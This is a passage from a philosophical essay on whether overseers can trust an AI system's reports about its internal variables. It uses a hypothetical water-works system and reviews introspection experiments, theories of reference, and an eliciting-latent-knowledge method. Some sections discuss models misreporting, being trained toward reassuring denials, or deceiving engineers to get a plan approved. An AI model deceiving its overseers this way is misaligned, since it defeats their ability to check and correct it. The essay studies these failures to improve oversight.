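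Chalmers suggests two ways to deal with this. An interpreter can include facts about the environment, although she may not know in advance which facts matter. Or she can settle for *narrow content*, which depends only on the system's internal states, and use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks such descriptions usually lose little explanatory power. For v, the narrow description would be something like "whatever around here causes readings of this kind and requires more chlorine". This is better than "whatever v tracks" because the engineers could apply it without consulting v and use it to decide where to take samples. But it describes the film and the deposit equally well, and they could find out which one they have only by taking a sample from the pipes.

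## Do a system's reports follow its internal variables?

Because v takes a day to read, the engineers ask the system about K and act on the answer, assuming that it follows v. If it doesn't, what v tracks and what the answers track are separate questions, and the engineers can't settle the second by studying v.

A *misreport* is a report that does not match the system's internal variable, whether by intent or because of a defect. Training helps a language model avoid misreports on familiar subjects. The training text contains many sentences about Paris, for example, so training can link the variables that represent Paris to the word "Paris". No such text exists for "K", so training may never have made the link the engineers are relying on. Researchers look for such links by changing something inside a model and then asking the model about the change.

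### Altered trials and sham trials

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight language models with published weights, ranging from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In each trial, Ferrara ran a model on an ordinary benchmark question, such as a school arithmetic problem, once normally and once with part of its internal computation altered. The main experiments altered the activations at layer 16, and further trials on three of the models altered other components at layers from 8 to 31. The method allows setting activations to zero, rescaling them, adding noise or replacing them with other activations. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. In the main experiments the model had not yet answered the benchmark question, so it could not look for mistakes in its own work.

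In a *sham trial*, Ferrara asked the same questions but changed nothing. Without sham trials, a model that always reported a change would get a perfect score.

Ferrara measured success by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Give each trial a score g, which is higher the more strongly the model indicates a change. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{sham}}).$$

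AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "yes" also gets 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "no" in all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials that produced a usable answer, so its AUROC was exactly 0.500. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered "yes" in 94.9 per cent of altered trials, but also in 89.5 per cent of sham trials. Ferrara tested these two models the most, and their combined AUROC over 11,216 pairs of trials was about 0.5007. Ferrara calculates that any real advantage over chance is below 0.15 percentage points. There is less evidence on the other six models, partly because some often failed to give a usable answer.

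Qwen's answers did not vary, but its stated confidence averaged 0.858 in sham trials and 0.620 in altered ones. An overseer who read only the "no" would miss this difference. If she treated lower confidence as the sign of an alteration, she would pick out the altered trial in about 65 of 100 random pairs of one sham and one altered trial (AUROC 0.647). However, Qwen had the strongest result of the eight models, and only one other showed a similar, weaker effect. The comparison with sham trials also doesn't show whether Qwen's confidence responded to the particular alteration or to any disturbance.

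The information was available inside the models. Linear probes on the altered layer distinguished altered trials from sham ones with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 per cent in Mistral. Probes on later layers classified all 48 test cases correctly.

Ferrara therefore argues that people should score reports against an internal reference, here the record of what the experimenter altered, rather than the model's own testimony. Without such a record, he points out, an accurate report and a plausible but inaccurate one would get the same score. The engineers have such a reference in v. They can log the system's answers about K and compare them with v when it becomes available the next day, provided they include plans for which v stayed low.

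### Planted concepts

Experiments on larger models have had better results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own Claude models and first published in 2025. To find a direction for the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

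A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the word for the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. A model that had already used the word could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it more likely to agree.

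Most trials still failed. In one, Lindsey injected the direction for "ocean", and the model denied detecting any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The direction affected its words, but its denial was wrong.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts, so they also removed from the model's activations a direction that makes it refuse. Without that direction, the model detected far more of the injections. The table compares these results with the others, showing how often each model said "yes" when there was a change (the hit rate) and when there was none (the false-alarm rate).

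| Model | Source | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ferrara | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Ferrara | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | about 20%, with the concept named | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B before chat training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B after chat training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 0% |
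| The same, without the refusal direction | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before chat training, Gemma answered "yes" about equally often whether or not the researchers had injected anything. After chat training, it rarely answered "yes", but when it did, the answer was evidence of an injection. Tests on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, traced the improvement to the stage that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers also found units in Gemma that promote "No" by default, and other units that suppress those units after an injection.

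The rates are not strictly comparable. Lindsey and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* added directions that stand for concepts, while most of Ferrara's alterations did not stand for concepts, and his models were smaller. Either difference could explain why his results were worse.

Researchers also dispute whether results of this kind should be called "introspection". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) considers models trained to describe their own activations, which explain their own internals better than other models can. It attributes this advantage to architecture, since a model already computes in its own representational space and another model would have to translate. An overseer needs the report to change when the variable changes, whether or not the mechanism is called introspection.

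### Reports of what fine-tuning changed

People often fine-tune published models, training them further for some task, and can unintentionally weaken their safety training. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the resulting models could report such side effects. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from a public website. For each, they measured how its responses to harmful requests differed from the original model's, and asked the fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a category such as fraud.

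They also trained *introspection adapters*, small add-on modules that teach a model to answer such questions. In the hardest test, both the fine-tuned models and the categories were new to the adapters:

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe on the activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
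| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| The new adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

When asked directly, the models were right less than a third of the time, worse than random guessing among the three answers. The new adapter clearly did better on Qwen than always giving the most common answer would, but barely did so on Gemma. When the three answers were weighted equally, it did worse on Gemma than the standard adapter, so part of its accuracy there probably came from favouring the most common answer. Yoshida and colleagues do not report hit or false-alarm rates.

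Unlike Ferrara, they scored the reports against measured behaviour, so a correct "riskier" could follow any trace that fine-tuning had left in the network. The reports seem to depend on such a trace. When two models differed only in their fine-tuning and received the same question, copying activations from one to the other moved the second model's judgement towards the first's.

### A matching report can follow something else

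Suppose the engineers compare the system's answers with v for six months and find that they almost always agree. The answers could still depend on something that usually accompanies v. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this situation in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to report the activation of one of its own neurons at a particular word in a text, and its reports on new text correlated strongly with the true values.

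Tang and colleagues then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. If the report depended on the neuron, it should have followed the new value. It often did for neurons in early layers at words close to the question, but it did no better than chance for neurons in late layers at words further back. The model had learned to estimate the neuron's value from other signals, which the researchers call *causal bypass*, and checking whether past reports matched the neuron's value would not have revealed this.

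The remedy was to include overwritten values in the training, so that only reports that followed the neuron earned a good score. This made the reports follow the neuron much more reliably and improved their accuracy on ordinary text, especially text unlike the training data. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

Other training has generalised further. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The model then correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, although the alterations used directions absent from its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections of new concepts and named 71.2 per cent correctly, with no false alarms. These models were trained to detect injections in general, whereas Tang and colleagues asked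 for the value of one particular neuron.

The engineers could use the same remedy on a copy of their system. They could set v to random values and train the copy to report them, which would give a quick reading of v before noon, even if they didn't know what v tracks. But Tang and colleagues found that when they trained only the model's processing of the question, and not of the earlier text, its reports did not follow overwritten values at all. The training had to change the part of the computation that produced the signal. Tang and colleagues added a penalty to limit changes in the model's ordinary predictions, but the engineers would still have to check whether v tracked the same thing after training.

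### Three causes of a gap

Suppose v is high and the system says that the plan does not involve K. The system may say "no" by default because there is no path from v to its words. Training may instead have rewarded answers that people approved of, and people at a water works prefer to hear that a plan is fine. Or the system may be deceiving the engineers, giving an answer it registers as false to get the plan through. On the dated-variable reading, the "no" is false in all three cases if v still tracks what it tracked at the dubbing. But the engineers would need to build a path from v to the system's words in the first case and change the rewards in the second, and neither repair would be enough in the third.

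*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of a missing path from internal variables to reports. The researchers altered the activations of OLMo 3 32B at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They could test this at different stages of training because the model's developers have published versions from many of them. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion words and word-pieces, a probe found the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, but the model's answers were right 11.1 per cent of the time, which is chance. Nobody had yet trained this version on human approval, and deception is hardly plausible so early in training. The model might also have been too undeveloped to follow the question. By the end of general training, before any chat training, it was right 89.6 per cent of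 the time.

Even then, its accuracy depended on which layer the researchers altered, falling to 37.7 per cent when they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0. So a model can report some of its internal variables more accurately than others. A successful probe does not show that the model can use the information. Rubin and colleagues' probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time even on an untrained network.

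Training for approved answers may suppress a system's ability to report its internal variables. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma's detection rate rose sharply when researchers removed its refusal direction. They had not taught it to detect anything, so it must already have had some path for detection, and something was suppressing its use. Adding one trained vector had a similar effect, raising detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. A single vector is unlikely to have created a new mechanism.

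Ferrara attributes his models' failures to the connection between their internal states and their words. Suppression is another possible explanation, at least for Qwen, because its confidence varied with the alterations while its answer never changed. Qwen succeeded after fine-tuning on 800 examples, but that training could have either created a connection or unblocked an existing one. Removing the refusal direction would be a more informative test.

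But that test would not catch every effect of approval. If people had rewarded the water-works system for reassuring answers, it might have learned to say "no" about K without refusing anything. Like the human simulator in the SmartVault, it would produce what its trainers accepted. The engineers would do better to check the training records, or to retrain a copy with different rewards and see whether its answers moved closer to v.

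None of these experiments can identify deception. A system that lies and a system trained to deny would both answer "no", and a probe could read the variable in both. Removing a refusal direction might lead either one to answer accurately. To show deception, researchers would need evidence that the system gives the false answer because that answer serves some aim. They could ask copies of the system about the same plan while varying whether a "yes" would stop it. If the answer changed with the consequences while v stayed the same, a missing path from v to the answer could not be the whole explanation. But training that rewarded reassuring answers only when a plan was at stake would produce the same pattern. Building a better path does not remove the danger of deception, and Lindsey warns that introspective awareness might make more advanced deception possible.

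### Answers that nobody can mark

These experiments can check a model's reports only where the experimenters already have a concept for the right answer. Lindsey knew he had injected "bread". Yoshida and colleagues knew what fraud was and measured it. The neurons that Tang and colleagues studied may have had no meaning that anyone could put into words, but the researchers still knew what a neuron's activation is and could check the number.

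Lindsey also injected random directions with no known meaning. At a high strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected them in 9 of 100 trials and said they were about things like "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". The model was right that something had been injected, but nobody could check whether "Pennsylvania" was right, and Lindsey suspects that the model made it up. Ferrara had the same problem when he planned to ask models which concept an alteration had removed. He left that part unscored because zeroing a set of activations or suppressing an uninterpreted unit provides no correct answer to score against.

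The engineers can therefore test whether the system's answers about K rise and fall with v, because this test requires only v. They cannot use the same methods to check whether its answer to "What is K?" is correct. If it answered "a bacterial film in the eastern main", they could raise v in a copy of the system and see whether the copy gave that answer more often, but an increase would show only that the answer depends on v, not that it is true.

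## How can the subject of the question change without the overseer noticing?

The engineers can compare the system's answers about K with the variable v to find out whether the answers have stopped following it. But if the answers and v move to a new subject together, they will still match, and the comparison won't reveal the change. We can count the false reports in each case using some invented numbers.

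### A thousand plans

Before the June update v tracked condition C, and afterwards it tracks condition D. Say that a plan has property A if it involves C, and property B if it involves D. The engineers have 1,000 plans to ask about, most of them variants that nobody will carry out:

| | Has B | Lacks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has A** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Lacks A** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

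On the day of the dubbing, v is high for the 100 plans with A and low for the rest, and the system honestly answers "yes" for those 100. Two things could happen next.

Event one is the update, after which v is high for the 110 plans with B. The system still reports v honestly, so it answers "yes" for those plans.

In *event two* there is no update, and v stays high for the plans with A, but the system starts answering "no" for 40 of those 100 plans.

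How many of the 1,000 reports are false depends on the reading of "K":

| Reading | False reports after event one | False reports after event two |
|---|---|---|
| Current-variable | 0 | 40 |
| Dated-variable | 30 | 40 |
| Current-report | 0 | 0 |
| Dated-report | 30 | 40 |

On the current-variable reading, the update makes "K" refer to D. The system answers "yes" for every plan that involves D and for no others, so all its reports are true. In event two, "K" still refers to C, so the 40 denials are false.

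On the dated-variable reading, "K" refers to C whatever happens to v. After the update, the system says "no" to the 10 plans that have only A and "yes" to the 20 that have only B, so 30 of its reports are false. It is still right about the 90 plans with both properties and the 880 with neither. In event two, the 40 denials are false, as before. The dated-report reading also gives 30 false reports after the update and 40 in event two, because the reports and v tracked the same condition at the dubbing.

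On the current-report reading, no report can be false, because the reports determine what "K" refers to. After event one, "K" refers to D because the answers have shifted to D. After event two, "K" refers to whatever distinguishes the 60 plans that still get a "yes", even if the "yes" is the only thing that distinguishes them.

An engineer who sees only the present reports cannot work out any of these numbers. She counts 110 "yes" answers after event one and 60 after event two. An honest system that had never changed its subject would also give 110 if ten more plans involved C, or 60 if fewer did. To count the errors, she would have to know which plans involve K. The two zeros on the current-report reading follow from a definition, but she cannot tell from the reports whether that reading is right.

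If she also reads v, she can detect event two, because she will find 40 plans with a high v and a "no". After event one, she will find no mismatch between v and the answers. If C is what spoils the water, ten harmful plans that used to get a "yes" now get a "no", and v matches the "no".

Even a direct contradiction in the log may not reveal the change. *Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns, 2020) discusses a dialogue about Alf, the student who learned "synecdoche" from his teacher. The teacher uses the word for a wider class of figures of speech. Alf says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, but takes it back when a linguist tells him he is wrong. Suppose Alf's word first got its meaning from the teacher and then, once he trusted the linguist, from her. Then he never contradicted himself, because his two statements were about different things.

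Thuns considers this a reason to deny that people ordinarily borrow meanings from whichever expert is at hand, since Alf has plainly changed his mind about a single subject. The engineers, however, may have set up this kind of borrowing. In April the system's answer is that a plan that has only A involves K, and in July its answer is that the same plan does not. On the current-variable reading both answers are true, even though the second looks like a correction of the first.

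### Madagascar and Turnip

An update happens on a particular date, but a word's referent can also change gradually. Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, used one such change to object to Kripke's picture of names. "Madagascar" once named a part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors, and the name came to refer to the island.

Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells a simplified version of the story. Polo intends to use "Madagascar" for whatever the sailors use it for, and he never gives up this intention. His readers likewise intend to use the name as he does. But Polo comes to believe that Madagascar is an island, and he passes this belief on. Mapmakers draw a large island off the east coast of Africa and label it "Madagascar". Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias drifts off course, comes upon a large island in about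 the right place, and takes it for the one on his map. The name's referent changed even though everyone in the chain tried to keep the old one. *Madagascar revisited* (2014), which traces the real history, also places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century.

On Kripke's picture, the chain should still lead back to the mainland. According to the University of Washington's *Evans*, a course handout on the 1973 paper, Evans thought Kripke had put the important causal link in the wrong place. For Evans, it lies between a thing and the information that speakers associate with the name. A name refers to the *dominant source* of that information, meaning whatever mostly gave rise to it, even if much of it is false. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island. Cappelen and Dever point out that some pieces of information carry more weight than others, so dominance can't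 be determined just by counting them.

Evans also imagined a youth nicknamed "Turnip" who leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the village elders mistake him for the youth and call him "Turnip". Younger villagers pick up the name from the elders, who eventually die. If the elders passed on little about the youth, nearly everything the survivors associate with the name comes from the hermit, and it has become his name. If they passed on a great deal, the name may still refer to the youth. The survivors would then admit, on learning the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip after all.

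The engineers also have a body of information about K: the March failures, a list of plans and a growing log. Until June, C is the source of nearly all of it. Then D starts to supply the new entries. On Evans's theory, "K" still refers to C just after the update, so 30 of the system's reports on the 1,000 plans are false, as on the dated readings. After enough months, D becomes the dominant source and "K" refers to D. The system could then give the same 1,000 answers without any mistakes, although nobody had corrected anything or could say on which day the 30 false answers became true. The change would be hard to see in the log, because 90 of the 110 plans that now get a "yes" also involve C.

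This is unwelcome for an overseer, because a mistake can become true if it lasts long enough. Not every mistake becomes true. In event two, the 60 plans that still get a "yes" all involve C, so C remains the dominant source and the 40 denials stay false.

Sainsbury (2025) argues that Evans's views need major modification to be consistent. Michaelson keeps the causal theory but drops the assumption that everything that determines what a name refers to has already happened when somebody uses it. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on *Heebie Jeebies* counts as the first scat because of what other musicians did later. In the same way, a use of "Madagascar" can turn out to have been an unintentional baptism of the island if a lasting practice grows out of it. Michaelson thinks the baptism was probably by Dias, who was the first to use the name while looking at the island.

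An engineer's log entry in July could then be either a mistake about C or the first use of a new word for D. Which it is depends on whether her colleagues discover the change and go back to the old use, or keep the new one for years. Like Polo, she cannot find out at the time by examining her own intentions.

### When a system's information changes source

Cappelen and Dever extend Evans's idea to AI with the example of a system that assesses economic health. It starts with data about the whole United States and produces outputs such as "Economy is doing great". Over time it comes to rely mostly on the data from California, perhaps because those data predict best, though it still receives the rest. To decide which economy the outputs are about, Cappelen and Dever apply their principle that an interpretation should maximise the interpreters' knowledge. If the outputs are very accurate about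 California and fairly accurate about the whole country, the answer depends on whether the users care more about precision or coverage.

The subject can change in at least two ways. New information can arrive from a different source, as in the village. Or the information can stay the same while the users' interests change, which changes what counts as dominant. If the engineers stopped worrying about bad water and started worrying about the cost of chemicals, "K" could come to refer to something else without any change in the system.

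In another of their cases, a bank trains a program on old loans to predict which applicants will default. Some defaults cost far more than others, so the bank retrains the program to minimise the money the bank loses. The program's answers may now mismatch actual defaults more often. Cappelen and Dever observe that the extra mismatches are mistakes only if "yes" still means "safe from default". If it has come to mean "safe from *costly* default", the subject has changed and the program is making no more mistakes than before. So even an overseer who could count the mismatches would have to decide whether the system had become less accurate or was now answering a different question.

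Finally, the bank lets the program experiment and scores it only on how well the bank is doing. Profits rise, but nobody can say what the program looks for in an application. Cappelen and Dever find it unsatisfying to answer that the program looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, because a human adviser who gave that answer would be holding something back. He must be looking for some property P *because* loans with that property help the bank, and we would want to know what P is. They conclude that control over what the program tests for has passed from the programmer to the program. At the water works, C plays the same role as P. "K is whatever predicts bad water" would explain why the system attends to C, but the engineers still wouldn't know what C is.

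A change of subject can be an improvement. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until its diagnoses often differ from the labels it was trained on. The detector might be correcting mistakes in those labels. It might have switched to a medically sounder category, since "cancer" could turn out to cover several different conditions. Or it might have drifted to a random, useless mixture of blood features.

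The June update could likewise have gone well or badly. If D turns out to spoil the water and C merely accompanies it, the engineers should prefer the 30 changed answers, even though they are false under the dated readings. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions about whether such a system has kept its subject have no settled answer yet, and that the answers will depend on speakers' decisions. If they are right, the engineers have good reason to decide and write down, before an update, what they would count as keeping the subject.

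### Deferring in a circle

After a few months, most entries about K record only that the system said "yes". Suppose the developers then train the system on the log so that it uses the vocabulary of the works. The engineers and the system now learn how to use "K" from each other, so they agree even though neither has checked v or the water.

Small losses can add up in such a loop. Suppose that in each round of training the system drops 5 per cent of the "yes" answers in the log, and that the engineers copy its new answers into the next log. Of the 100 plans with A, the number that still get a "yes" after n rounds is

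$$100 \times 0.95^{n},$$

which is about 60 after ten rounds. On the dated readings this means about 40 false denials, as many as in event two. But the system never set out to deny anything, and in every round it reproduced 95 per cent of the "yes" answers it had trained on. An engineer who checked each version against the latest log would have seen ten good results in a row.

A word that people use in this way may not refer to anything. Under Recanati's *Groundedness Thesis*, which Thuns examines, a deferential use of a word is grounded only if someone at the other end of the chain uses the word without deferring. In an example from Woodfield, the members of a sect believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". Each relies on somebody else to know what this means, but nobody knows, including the guru. On Recanati's account, their statement has no truth conditions.

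If v tracked C when the engineers coined "K" in April, the word started out better grounded than "alpha-enlightened". The engineers tied it to a variable rather than deferring to anyone's use of it, so a chain of deference that leads back to them is grounded. But if today's engineers and the system each defer to the other's current use, the chain never leads back to that original use. And if v never tracked anything in particular, "K" is as empty as "alpha-enlightened", even though the engineers and the system could go on agreeing about it for years.

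Thuns accepts some circles of deference. Scientists who study a disease may defer to one another, each on a different point, so that none of them uses its name entirely without deference. They are fallible guides to what the word means, but nobody needs a single perfect expert. This seems right for the scientists because they also examine patients, which keeps giving them new information that can expose a mistake they all share. The engineers and the system at the works lack this check because they only pass the same answers back and forth.

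Thuns ultimately rejects groundedness as a claim about meaning. Present experts can all be wrong, so a defender of the thesis would have to say that speakers defer to ideal future experts. Thuns finds this too extravagant and suggests that many words are indeterminate, with boundaries that shift as people use them.

Suppose fishermen of the past had also used the name "whale" for some very large fish that looked like whales. We might now say that those fish were never really whales. Thuns replies that the word did apply to them then and that its application has since changed, so our confident verdict about the past is mistaken. Something similar could happen to "K" after ten rounds of circular training. A chemist who discovered C might say that the system had been wrong about 40 plans all along, when "K" no longer had a boundary definite enough for the system's answers to be wrong. An overseer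 who wants errors to be possible shouldn't rely on a theory of meaning to settle this. She can prevent circular training by recording where each entry came from and keeping the system's own answers out of its training data.

### What the system inherits from human text

One might object that the circle never closes, because a language model learns from human text, which is already about things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) develops this objection with the example of Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano in a one-sentence article stating that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing.

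According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the history of the word separates Luke from the ants. His use of "Peano" traces back through other speakers to Peano himself. The text that a language model trains on has the same kind of history, so the model's "Peano" may refer to him too, even though the model has no experience of him. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether language models belong to our speech community in the relevant way, and they leave that question open.

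Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone cannot determine what a word refers to. Every event in the history of the word "water" that involved H₂O also involved oxygen, so something besides history must explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. In Kripke's account, a speaker must also intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from, and Ostertag doubts that language models have such intentions. He accepts that if they do, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring.

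The engineers can ignore this dispute for words like "pump" and "chlorine". Their own words refer to pumps and chlorine regardless of what, if anything, the system's words refer to, and they can compare its answers with the equipment. "K" is different because it has never appeared in human text outside the works. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the system's "K" refers to whatever the engineers' "K" already referred to. That would help in one respect, because the system would be one more user of the word, with no special authority over its meaning, and a "no" to a plan that involves C would be false in the way Luke's message is false.

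But the system can't inherit a distinction that the engineers never made in their use of "K". Suppose all the plans that the engineers discussed in their first weeks came from the 90 with both A and B. Then C and D have been present equally often in the history of "K", like H₂O and oxygen in the history of "water", and the system would find no reason in the log to apply the word to one condition rather than the other. Ostertag considers whether deference could settle which of the two "water" refers to, and remarks that a whole community cannot intelligibly defer to itself. The engineers and the system are the whole community of users of "K", so anything that favours C has to come from outside their conversation. At the dubbing it came from v, which would have been high for a plan with only A even if nobody had yet drawn one up.

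### Putting a date on the description

If v supplied the referent at the dubbing, the engineers can try to keep it by defining K as whatever v tracked on 14 April. Later updates cannot change what this dated description picks out. It still picks out C after event one. It also picks out C after ten rounds of circular training, so the 40 denials are false.

The date alone doesn't settle what v tracked, because the system drew up only one plan on 14 April, and nobody can tell what a variable tracks from a single plan. The definition should also name the version of the system that was running that day, and perhaps the meters and water supply it was working with. Under that definition, v tracked whatever that version would have responded to in those circumstances, on the engineers' chosen account of tracking.

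Even with these details, a date does more to fix what the description refers to than what the word refers to. Polo's intention to mean what the sailors meant amounted to a dated description, and "what those sailors called Madagascar" still describes the mainland. The name's reference changed because people came to use it in a way that no longer depended on the sailors. The reference of "K" could change in the same way if the engineers file their definition and never look at it again. The village elders could have kept "Turnip" as the youth's name by passing on enough about him. Likewise, the engineers will do better if every new colleague who learns about K also learns the definition, the list of April plans and their values of v. If Michaelson is right that later events help determine what earlier uses referred to, this record cannot guarantee that the reference stays the same, but it makes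 people who discover a change much more likely to treat it as a mistake and return to the original definition.

Tying a definition to a date also preserves any faults present on that date. Suppose the system was already denying K for 40 of the 100 plans with A when the engineers tied their word to its reports. On the dated-report reading, K is then whatever set the other 60 apart. If the developers later made the system honest and it said "yes" to all 100, 40 of those honest answers would be false on this reading. A definition tied to v would avoid this problem, since v was high for all 100, but it would preserve any fault in v. If v responded to a jumble of conditions in April, a definition dated to April would keep referring to that jumble.

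Under the dated-variable reading, K stays the same after the update, but the engineers lose their detector for it. Before the update, they could check the system's answers against v. Now v tracks D, so a high value no longer shows that a plan involves K. Dating the stipulation doesn't give them another way to check whether a new report is true, and they still don't know what K is. Under the current-variable reading, v still detects K, but "K" now refers to something else.

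### Keeping a frozen copy

They can get the detector back if they kept an unaltered copy of the April version. They feed all 1,000 plans to the copy, read v in its activations, and compare the result with what the working system says:

| Compare the system's reports with | Mismatches after event one | Mismatches after event two |
|---|---|---|
| v in the working system | 0 | 40 |
| v in the frozen copy | 30 | 40 |

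The bottom row shows how many reports are false under the dated-variable reading, which the engineers could not count before. A log of old values of v would give them the same numbers for plans they had already recorded, but the copy also works for plans that nobody had thought of in April. The engineers can also experiment on the copy, and if someone invents a better way to interpret activations five years from now, they can apply it to the April v.

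The copy is especially useful when the developers replace the whole network instead of retraining it. The new network might not contain any variable that could reasonably be called "v", and "K" may then have no referent on the current-variable reading. With the copy, the engineers can still ask about the condition they started with.

From the copy, the engineers learn that two versions of one system disagree on 30 plans. They don't learn what C and D are or which of them spoils the water, so they cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the update was a setback or an improvement. The copy also has every defect that the April version had. If the engineers ask it questions in words instead of reading v, they are again relying on reports, now from an older system.

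Freezing the system also doesn't stop its surroundings from changing, and what a program's outputs are about depends partly on where and how people use it. Cappelen and Dever describe a program called Lockdown that judges whether it is safe to go outdoors. Its "safe" is about Oslo when Albert runs it there and about Stockholm when Beth runs the same program there. They also ask whether a program that learned to recognise ducks on a computer in Oslo is still about ducks after someone emails it to Austin, and they do not think Kripke's account settles such cases by itself.

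Suppose the town switches from river water to borehole water. The readings that C used to cause might now come from a harmless mineral, and the copy's v would rise for the mineral. If the engineers define K as whatever v in the copy tracks *now*, K again depends on a current reading, and a change in the water supply can change the subject of their question, as the June update did. They would do better to treat the copy as an old gauge for C that may need replacing when conditions change. But they can't tell from the gauge alone that it has stopped working, for the same reason that they couldn't distinguish a bacterial film from a mineral deposit by looking inside identical copies of the system.

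## Can cases the overseer understands hold the subject fixed?

The engineers cannot tell from the frozen copy alone whether its v still responds to C. They need something to compare it with, and they can judge some plans without consulting v or the system. They can test the water in a laboratory. When it fails, they can dig up pipes and strip down pumps until they find a familiar cause or have looked everywhere they know to look. Suppose they have done this for 200 plans and found 12 failures that no familiar cause explains. They could then define K as whatever explains those 12 failures, instead of defining it by v.

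An *anchor* is anything that helps settle the referent and does not depend on the system's present variable or report. The engineers' 200 *trusted cases*, whose outcomes people can vouch for, could serve as one. The engineers sorted them by what happened to the water, not by the value of v, so a fault in v cannot have affected the sorting, and no update can change what happened in those cases. But "K" also has to refer to something in plans unlike any of the 200, and it isn't obvious that a list of past cases can settle what that is.

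### Miasma and strawberries

For centuries doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, a poisonous vapour they thought rose from rotting matter. Suppose a doctor who believes in miasma asks an AI system whether there is any in a certain village. The answer "no, there is no such thing" would be correct on a strict reading but would not help her patients. Christiano and colleagues favour a looser reading, on which "miasma" names whatever actually causes the usual pattern of illness, but not a poisoning that imitates it. On that reading, "yes" would be false if someone had put a substance in the village well that caused the same symptoms, even if the doctor could not tell this outbreak from the others.

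Le Verrier succeeded with Neptune using a description of this kind. The doctor has a false theory, but her word still refers to something, and a report about it can be wrong. Past outbreaks fix what her word refers to, and the poisoner cannot change those outbreaks.

This works only if the outbreaks had a common cause. Doctors blamed miasma for cholera, which comes from a bacterium in contaminated water, and for malaria, which comes from a parasite that mosquitoes carry. If the doctor's usual pattern includes both diseases, "whatever produces it" might refer to a pair of unrelated organisms or to nothing. The same would be true of "K" if the 12 failures had several causes.

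Christiano and colleagues' other example is a strawberry. Suppose an AI system produces sweet red objects by a process that nobody can follow. These objects might perfectly fit a description of a strawberry's look and taste. But one can trace a real strawberry back through generations of plants to ones that were alive before anyone switched the system on. The system might imitate any present property of the fruit, but it cannot change which plants existed before it.

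The system drew up the plans behind all 12 failures, so it might have caused the failures or made them look alike. If the works also had unexplained failures before it had an AI system, the engineers could define K by those instead.

Relying on ancestry has two drawbacks. It excludes a fruit that matches a strawberry atom for atom but has a different ancestry, even though nobody would be worse off for eating it. Someone also has to trace the ancestry, and if only the system can do that, the overseer has to rely on another of its reports.

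### Checking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a sequel to the report on the SmartVault, describes a method that resembles the treatment of "miasma". Applied to the diamond, it has four steps:

1. Collect situations in which the cameras show the diamond staying in the vault and it really does stay there.
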